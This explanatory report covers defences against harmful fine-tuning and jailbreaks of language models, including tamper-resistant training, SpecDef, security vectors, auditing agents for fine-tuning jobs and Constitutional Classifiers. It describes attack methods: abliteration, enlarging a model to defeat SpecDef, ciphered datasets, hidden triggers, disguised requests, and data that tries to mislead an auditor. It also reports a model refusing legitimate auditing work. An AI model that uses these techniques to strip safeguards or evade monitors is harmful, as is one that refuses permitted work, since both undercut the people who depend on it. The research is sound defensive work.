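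| A link between learning harm and losing ability | When training has broken the link | SEAM, SDD |

In the first form, for example, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise  [the largest value of L_align(θ + δ) for any δ in Δ] + λ × L_c(θ)

The loss L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does ordinary tasks well, and L_c covers only the ordinary tasks. δ is a change to the weights or activations, Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose Δ contains all changes to the weights up to size 1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. After 100 steps, the attacker reaches the edge of Δ. The model might still refuse beyond that point, but the objective doesn't require it to.

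The argument shows that these defences come with no guarantee, but not that they must fail as soon as an attack goes beyond those used in training. TAR withstood many attacks about eight times as long as the ones in its training. Only an experiment can show how soon a defence fails.

Zloczower and colleagues therefore applied six defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run made three passes through the data, a total of 3,375 steps. The researchers used three learning rates and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run. In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

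That every score went up is a weak result in itself, because even the tiny increase of 0.022 counts. The comparison with undefended models is more telling. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so after three passes the defences had made practically no difference. (These figures use the smaller type of judge and other questions, so they can't be set against TamperBench's main scores.)

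The paper says that most of the defences delayed the attack, but its curves suggest that the delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. However, the learning rate was still increasing during the first 337 steps, which makes it hard to tell exactly when each defence failed.

The attacked models varied a good deal in harmfulness and general ability. Attacking Llama-2 protected by Vaccine, a method that trains refusals while disturbing the activations, raised its harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general ability from 45.1% to 53.7%. Zephyr was protected by CTRAP, which trains a model to break down after a simulated harmful step. Its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but its ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, far from the collapse CTRAP is meant to cause.

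VAA, which trains refusals under disturbed weights and puts more emphasis on the examples the model handles worst, was the exception. On Zephyr, its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but the defence lowered the model's starting ability to 42.5%, against 66.4% for the ordinary model. On Qwen3-8B, VAA did not prevent a rise in harmfulness, but at the highest learning rate the model's ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would make it of little use to an attacker.

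The researchers ran each attack only once per setting and always with the same data. They did not test TAR, SEAM or any defence of RepNoise's type. They also note that an attack of 3,375 steps is still limited, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not last under a longer attack either. They recommend tracking harmfulness and ability throughout a long attack, and attacking an undefended model in the same way for comparison.

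### What slowing an attack can achieve

If attackers can always train for longer, a developer might try to make each training step less productive. Suppose an error shrinks by 10% with each step. After k steps, 0.9^k of it remains, so it falls to 1% after 44 steps. If the defence cuts progress to 1% a step, 0.99^k remains, and the attacker needs about 458 steps. At 0.1% a step, the attacker needs about 4,600. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the slowdown, but the error still shrinks towards zero. If thousands of steps cost tens of dollars, an attack ten times as long costs hundreds.

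*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the February 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues that also retested TAR and RepNoise, considers three ways to slow training. The first is to trap the model in a bad local optimum, as SOPHON's inventors hoped to do. The paper cites research showing that such traps are rare in large networks and practically impossible to search for, and that training with added noise can escape them. The second is to move the weights far from any that suit the harmful task, but a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, and methods that push it away have not worked. The third is to increase the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes.

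Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. If the learning rate is too high, training overshoots in the steep direction and the loss keeps growing. A safe rate is 1 divided by the steepest curvature, here 0.1. Each step then removes 0.1 × 1, or 10%, of the remaining distance to the goal in the shallow direction, so the attacker needs 44 steps to get within 1%. If the defender raises the steepest curvature to 100, the safe rate drops to 0.01. Each step then removes only 1% of the remaining distance in the shallow direction, and the attacker needs 458 steps.

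### SpecDef

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. These factors are called singular values, and together they form the matrix's spectrum. Rosati and colleagues proved a lower limit on the loss's maximum curvature. The limit depends on the largest singular value of a chosen matrix and on how the directions of neighbouring matrices line up. A developer can therefore increase the maximum curvature by making that singular value large enough.

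Doing only this would ruin the model, so their method, SpecDef, also adds a layer that cancels the change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3. SpecDef might replace it with one that multiplies by 30,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.0001. The output stays the same, but if training changes the second number by just 0.001, the output changes by 30 times the input. If the two layers had instead multiplied by 3 and 1, the same change would have altered the output by only 0.003 times the input. To avoid breaking the model, an attacker needs such a low learning rate that the updates can be too small to register at the computer's limited precision.

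SpecDef needs no training. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds. In the team's tests, it changed general ability scores by at most one point, even when it multiplied the chosen factors by a billion.

The team tested SpecDef on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought the model back above 60% accuracy in 20 to 120 steps. When SpecDef had multiplied 25 factors in each of five layers by 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model after about ten steps in every run, at every learning rate, and accuracy was no better than guessing. The team counted a model as broken once a standard measure of its text-prediction error had doubled. With a high enough multiplier, SpecDef also held against three training methods designed to cope with uneven curvature.

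Too low a multiplier can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as it doesn't break down. On a set of harmful requests, an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B needed 293 steps at the lowest learning rate to pass a harmfulness of 0.6. With a multiplier of 10,000, the runs reached about 0.62 on average after 13 steps, although at least one of them broke down. The multiplier had to reach one million before every run failed. A developer would therefore have to test the multiplier against each kind of misuse.

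### The limit on methods of this kind

SpecDef's protection depends on the attacker training the model in the form they received it. The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can get round it by making the model larger. If M is the largest stretching factor in the network, making the model about k times as large lets the attacker reduce that factor to the k-th root of M. For a factor of one million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. The defender can raise M with almost no downside, but the size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M.

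The proof covers a broad class of methods beyond SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues show that, under fairly ordinary assumptions about the network and its data, the weight matrices are the only place where a developer can increase curvature without limit and without changing the model's answers. They also claim that any method based on slowing training is open to the same attack. This claim also depends on their argument against the other two routes, local optima and distance. That argument rests on earlier research, not on the proof.

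They tried the attack on a complete small model with 360 million weights, which SpecDef had enlarged to 876 million. To restore normal training, they had to make the protected model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for one million, and ten times for ten million. In the last case the attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which is a minor inconvenience. But a model such as gpt-oss-120b would have more than a trillion weights if it were made ten times as large, and few people have the hardware to train that. SpecDef is therefore still somewhat useful against attackers with little money or skill, but the team doesn't expect it to stop a state that wants to develop weapons.

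SpecDef may be more useful against accidents, such as a company removing a model's refusals while adapting it. But it blocks all fine-tuning, so the company could not adapt the model. The researchers hope later versions will affect only certain kinds of data.

The proof would not apply to a defence that leaves the attacker nothing to recover. In the same team's tests, the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted longer than any of the older defences, but at the highest learning rate it too scored above 60% on the public biology test after 126 steps.

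### Training against attacks that skip fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues, who attacked TAR and SEAM without any training, also propose a defence against one of their attacks, abliteration, which edits a model directly to suppress its refusals. The defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), repeatedly makes such an edit to a copy of the model during training and measures how well the edited copy predicts harmful answers. It then changes the original weights so that an edited copy would do worse, while also training the model on safe answers. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence.

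The table shows how often abliteration succeeded on a Google model with a billion weights, and how often the unattacked model refused harmless requests.

| Existing defence | Attack success, without → with ART | Harmless requests refused, without → with ART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% → 49% | 0% → 11% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 3% → 9% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 13.5% → 5% |

ART helped in all three cases, but an attack that works half the time is still a serious problem when the attacker can try again. Refusing 11% of harmless requests would also annoy users of a model that had refused none before. Like TAR, ART prepares the model for a simulated attack, so there is no reason to expect it to resist edits that differ much from the simulated ones.

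On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Adding ART to TAR gave the best combined result, lowering the success rate of fine-tuning from 50% with TAR alone to 43%, and that of abliteration from 83% to 67%. Yet in the paper's main experiment, on the same model and the same set of harmful questions, abliteration succeeded against TAR only 26% of the time. TAR's resistance to this attack evidently depends heavily on how the developer trains it. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, made an attacked model as safe as an unattacked one.

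## Auditing agents: checking what customers do with a fine-tuning service

Some defences that fail once the weights are public may still help in a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the training. The provider can also inspect the data before training and test the new model before the customer can use it. In 2025, researchers gave both tasks to an AI agent. It caught just over half of the malicious fine-tuning jobs, including some that simpler checks had missed.

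### Checks before, during and after training

The customer usually uploads a file of example conversations. Each contains a user's message, the wanted answer and sometimes a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model. The provider can intervene at four points:

| Stage | What the provider can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screen each example for harmful content | The examples may look harmless |
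| During training | Add safety examples, or restrict what the training can change | Some of the harm may get through |
| Before the customer gets access | Test the new model with harmful requests | The model may misbehave only after a hidden trigger |
| In use | Filter requests and answers | Harmful text may be in code |

The provider can also check who the customer is before accepting a job, but no single check is likely to be enough. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks and defences by stage and tested them against each other. Defences from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and the results also depended on the model.

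The simplest measure during training is to mix in safety examples. This weakened an attack by Qi and colleagues in 2023 but did not stop it. A more elaborate method from the same year tried to stop the model from learning anything harmful.

### Security vectors

Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, so a model that already gives the answers in the training data changes little. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, used this to protect a model while it trains on harmful data. They made the model temporarily harmful with a small add-on, so that training on harmful examples changed it little, and removed the add-on afterwards.

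The add-on, which they called "security vectors", consists of LoRA matrices. The method has three stages:

1. The provider freezes the model's weights and trains only the security vectors on harmful questions and answers. With the vectors switched on, the model now complies with harmful requests.
2. The provider fine-tunes the model on the customer's data with the vectors switched on but frozen. Only the model's own weights change.
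3. The provider removes the vectors and deploys the model without them.

If θ stands for the model's weights and θ_s for the security vectors, the second stage looks for weights θ that

minimise  E[L(f(θ, θ_s))] on the customer's data

Here f(θ, θ_s) is the model with the vectors switched on, L is the usual loss and E is an average over the data. The customer then gets f(θ), the model without the vectors.

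Suppose a well-behaved model gives the next word in a harmful answer a probability of 1%. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that word has a size of 0.99, so training on the example changes the weights a lot. If the vectors raise the probability to 99%, the size falls to 0.01. The vectors should make little difference to how well the model predicts an ordinary example, such as a question about a company's products, so the model can learn it normally.

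The provider makes the vectors for a particular set of weights, but the customer's training gradually changes those weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the vectors while also training the model, taking several steps on the vectors for each step on the model.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7b-Chat, using vectors trained on only 100 harmful examples. The table gives the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning, which is the share of answers with the worst score, averaged over three sets of harmful questions. Qi and colleagues used the same measure in their experiment, but the judge here was GPT-3.5. The harmless task was to memorise facts about 100 invented people and give them in a fixed format.

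| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples that instil obedience | 60% | 0% |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 openly harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| Harmless task only | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless task and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

The protected model also learned the harmless task perfectly, even when the data contained 1,000 harmful examples. Its general knowledge stayed the same, but training on the largest harmful dataset lowered its school mathematics score from 22.2% to 20.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 19.6%. After training on the obedience examples, the model adopted the name of the obedient character in the data but still refused harmful requests.

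These are very good results, and the team had trained the protected model for more passes than the unprotected one to give it more opportunity to learn the harmful behaviour. But the openly harmful examples came from the same collection as those used to make the vectors, a weakness the RepNoise tests shared. Protection also weakened when the learning rate was five times the one used to make the vectors, though new vectors made at the higher rate restored it. This is a small problem for a fine-tuning service, because the provider sets the learning rate. Someone who has downloaded the weights, however, can train without the vectors.

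The method depends on the vectors already producing whatever harmful behaviour the data teaches. Vectors trained on harmful answers in plain English would probably do little against a dataset that teaches the model to give them in a private code, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this case.

### Data that is harmful only as a whole

A filter that checks examples one at a time can miss harmful behavior that a dataset teaches only as a whole. The obedience examples look normal individually because customers usually want a model to follow instructions. In another dataset, every readable example is harmless and the rest look like gibberish, but together they teach the model a code in which it will later answer harmful requests. A stricter filter would not solve this problem, because the harm lies in the pattern across examples and in how the customer intends to use the model.

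In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the datasets from eight attacks of this sort in earlier research. The tool flagged nothing in most of them. It flagged examples in two, but the flagged examples came from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset on which both attacks were based. The tool flagged almost 11% of HelpSteer, including a passage about why people fear death. In one of the two attack datasets, 1% of the examples were adversarial, and the tool flagged none of those.

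Testing the finished model with ordinary harmful requests did not reliably reveal the problem either. Many of the models looked fairly safe until the researchers used the right code, trigger or system prompt. The researchers had trained the models on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight attacks had passed its existing checks.

### What the auditing agent can see and do

The team's solution was to have an AI model investigate each job as a human analyst might. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. It had access to the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and it could use six tools in any order:

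- read individual examples from the dataset
- get a summary of the whole dataset, which other models compile piece by piece
- send the same request to both models and compare the answers
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- run that test in a modified form, for example with a trigger or code added to every request
- write and run short programs, mostly to encode and decode text

At the end, the agent wrote a report and gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats every job that scores at or above it as malicious. When the agent had only the dataset and could query the models, an audit took about 24 turns and several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. The other tools added to the cost.

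The eight malicious models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1:

| Kind of attack | Number | Why simple checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt that comes to work as a jailbreak | 2 | The model misbehaves only with that prompt |
| A code | 2 | Harmful text appears only in encoded form |
| A few adversarial examples among many ordinary ones | 1 | They make up 1% of the data |
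| Computer code with security holes | 1 | The data concern programming, but the model becomes harmful on other subjects too |
| The same, with a trigger | 1 | The model behaves normally without the trigger |
| "Subliminal learning" | 1 | The data are number sequences written by a harmful model |

The five benign models had trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code labelled as teaching material. The last two were deliberately difficult cases. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and the study included more than 1,400 audits in total.

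### What it caught

The agent detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1% when it had all the tools except the unmodified test. The table shows how the detection rate varied with the tools and the false positive rate the provider would accept.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
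| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries and modified test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Talking to the models was almost useless unless the agent had also seen the dataset, which showed what to ask about. For the simpler code, a substitution cipher, the agent worked out the code from three examples and sent both models an encoded request for help with making a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in code, which the agent decoded. Neither content moderation nor an ordinary safety test had caught this attack.

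The agent also identified the trigger in the insecure-code attack. Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a model with such a trigger can look safe in an ordinary test, but an auditor who can read the training data may find the trigger there. Using the summaries, the agent found the adversarial examples that made up 1% of a dataset, which it would probably have missed by reading only a few examples.

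### Where it stayed weak

With the full set of tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, but detection rates varied widely. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the dataset contains no sign of the attack. It also had trouble with the second code, which hides a message in lines of poetry and requires keeping track of word order over a long text.

The 1% false positive rate is a very rough estimate, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. Even if the audits had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of more than 5%. The researchers also chose the threshold, a score of 9, using the same audits they used to measure performance. Raising it to 10 would have avoided the false alarm but cut the detection rate to 6.2%.

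Another result suggests that these figures are unstable. When the agent could not run programs but kept its other tools, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 4.2% instead of 56.2%. At a 5% false positive rate, it was almost unchanged, at 59.5%. A few high scores for benign models could explain the large gap between 4.2% and 59.5%.

Some of the supposed errors were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful, and even training on Alpaca can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers accept that a provider may want to stop fine-tuning that makes a model harmful by accident, but they count every alarm about these models as a false positive. They also acknowledge a deeper problem with the definition, which is that a sufficiently skilled auditor can jailbreak an ordinary model and then blame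 the fine-tuning.

An attacker who knows about the audit could try to confuse the agent, or include instructions in the dataset to ignore what it finds. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. An attacker might also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three would get through is 82%. A provider can prevent repeated attempts by suspending a customer after the first confirmed case, provided the customer cannot easily open another account.

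Detection improved considerably when the researchers combined several audits. Ten agents, each with access only to the dataset and the two models, audited the same job, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. This caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. At about $1 per audit, the combined audit would cost somewhat more than $10, less than a tenth of the average price of a job. But with no false positives in 100 audits, the true false-positive rate could still be around 3%.

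Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the two basic tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with codes and questions about weapons. Much stronger models have appeared since then. They would probably make better auditors if their developers let them do this work, but attackers can use better models too.

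### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

How useful an alarm is depends on how common malicious jobs are. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the audit catches between five and six of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs. The share of flags that are right is therefore

5.62 / (5.62 + 99.9) = 5.3%

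About 19 of every 20 flags are false alarms, and four or five malicious jobs get through. The number of malicious jobs is an assumption, and the result changes a great deal with it:

| Malicious jobs among 10,000 | Caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |

A provider that automatically rejected every flagged job would turn away far more honest customers than attackers. The audit works much better as a way to choose which jobs a person should review. In the middle case, about one in 19 flagged jobs is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of all jobs, and reviewers examine about 105 jobs instead of 10,000. At an hour per job, that would take one person less than three weeks. Accepting a 5% false positive rate would increase false alarms from about 100 to about 500, while the expected number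 of attacks caught would rise only from 5.6 to 6.0.

The reviewer would also have the agent's report, with the suspicious examples and the answers of the original and fine-tuned models. It's fairly easy to check whether the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer that the original refused to give. It's harder to tell whether the customer intended this, because fine-tuning on a harmless dataset can also lead a model to give harmful answers. When the intent is unclear, the provider could retrain the model with added safety examples rather than turn the customer away.

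Some customers would probably face more false alarms than others. Of the benign models, the one trained on proteins and disease received particularly high risk scores, because the agent classified its data as containing false medical information. Companies working in medicine or computer security, or in languages that the auditor handles poorly, could therefore face repeated delays, since they would submit similar data each time. Review also means that the provider's staff read data that a customer may consider confidential.

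These estimates assume that attackers use the eight methods equally often. Real attackers would favour the methods that the audit tends to miss, so the true detection rate could be lower. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still evade their agent frequently and that it needs more work before providers can rely on it.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to let ordinary customers fine-tune their strongest models. OpenAI is closing the service on which researchers tested most of these attacks. In an email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the company said it was "winding down" its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI has accepted no new fine-tuning customers since 7 May 2026. Since July, existing customers have been able to start new jobs only if they had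 used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, they will not be able to start any.

Remaining customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The newer GPT-5 models seem never to have been part of the service. A reply in another forum thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), confirmed in April that OpenAI's documentation did not list them as available for fine-tuning. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure, so there is no evidence that misuse played a part.

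Google is moving in the other direction, though with a delay. In April 2026, a customer asked in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* how to replace a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was about to shut down, since no Gemini 3 model could yet be fine-tuned. On 20 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that fine-tuning was generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model in Google's faster and cheaper line. The notes already mention a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, but the announcement covers only Flash. Customers can have Google evaluate a fine-tuned model automatically, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes this as optional, so an attacker could skip it.

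Google Cloud is also previewing reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a program or model that scores answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A customer could then teach harmful behavior through the scoring rule, without any harmful example answers, so an auditor would need to examine that rule too. Egler and colleagues tested only training on example answers.

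Anthropic offers fine-tuning only for an old model. *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) introduced fine-tuning, through Amazon's cloud service, for what was then Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model, alongside several Amazon models and some of Meta's Llama models.

Customers who want to fine-tune a stronger model can turn to companies that host open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises fine-tuning Qwen, GLM and Kimi models "into custom models you own". Crusoe, another cloud company, started a similar service in July. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) reports that Crusoe's customers choose an open-weight model, upload their data and can download the finished weights. Such a company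 could run the same audit as OpenAI or Google, since it has the dataset and both the original and fine-tuned models. But it would have to catch a malicious job before handing over the weights, and a customer it turned away could still download the original model and fine-tune it privately.

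## Constitutional Classifiers: screening each request and answer

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request and every answer, whether or not a customer has fine-tuned the model. Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to a chatbot, one to check what users ask and one to check what the chatbot answers. Neither changes the chatbot's weights, so in principle the same classifiers could protect any model.

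### From written rules to a trained filter

The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether an answer is correct, so a trick that works only occasionally should add much less danger. They built the guard in four stages:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list helps to keep the guard from refusing too much.
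2. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developer adds harmless texts and fine-tunes two language models on the whole collection, one as the input classifier and one as the output classifier.

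When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The input classifier reads the whole request before the chatbot answers. It also blocks attempts to set up a code with the chatbot, because the output classifier reads only the answer and might miss harmful content written in code.

Users watch an answer appear word by word, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the program stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

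λ × L_NTP + the sum over all tokens t of L_BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the answer is harmful. L_BCE is −log(p_t) if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − p_t) if it is not. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. During the first three-quarters of training, p_t gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far, because in use the classifier stops an answer as soon as one estimate passes the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and the estimates are 10%, 70% and 20%, the classifier stops the answer at the second token, and the third estimate has no effect.

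### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 were active. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. A language model graded each answer against one from a version of Claude without refusal training, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

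None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required the full level of detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports. Many of the strongest reports succeeded more by exploiting weaknesses in the grading than by getting past the classifiers, because they made the questions almost harmless or the answers very long. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak but depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

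Simon Willison objected on his blog to the goal of finding a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues think partial success is much less dangerous. They give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, the rate their best participant achieved. If ten steps all need detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who needs help with only two of them would succeed 36% of the time, so Willison's objection is a serious one when the attacker already has some expertise.

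The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Refusing that much makes a system harder to jailbreak, so the bounty could not show whether one with few enough refusals to be usable would also resist jailbreaks.

### A version people could use

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. To test the classifiers, they generated thousands of jailbreak prompts, including many kinds that were not in the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper.

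In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, where most of the affected users would be students and scientists. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, which suggests that covering more kinds of harm leads to more refusals of ordinary requests.

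The 4.4% figure may somewhat understate how often jailbreaks succeed, because the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own collection of jailbreaks. The attacks were also automated, whereas a person can change tactics after each refusal.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to jailbreak the system, with eight levels that each asked a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did by the end, and they received $55,000 in total. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The successful methods mostly disguised the request or the answer, and Anthropic's later design counters this by judging the two together.

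Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate users who kept setting them off and patch any weakness they found. But the challenge lasted only a week, and a determined group could work for much longer.

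### Judging both sides of the conversation

Further testing showed how much separating the two classifiers helped attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against a guard with separate input and output classifiers. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

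Disguising a request also makes the model less useful. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The researchers worry about this gap because an attacker may find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

Their first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the request. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless if it is read without the request in which the user redefined the words. This change made high-risk jailbreaks rarer, but screening took 50% more computation.

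To save money, they then used two classifiers in sequence. A small one checks every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small one can wrongly flag many exchanges without annoying users, since a flag only leads to a second check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost to less than a fifth of what it had been.

### Reading the model's own activations

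The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model produces anyway:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ is the list of activations from all layers at the current token, W holds one learned number for each of them, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a probability p that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

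A probe that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of causing one, a 500-token answer would be wrongly cut off about 5% of the time. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd score has little effect.

The training labels cause another difficulty, because they cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the loss at each token t by

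exp(z_t / τ) / the sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens

where z_t is the averaged score before σ is applied, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm is expensive.

In the finished system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the program combines their scores:

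final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two tend to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. The table compares the four designs.

| Guard | Computing cost (first row = 100%) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
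| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

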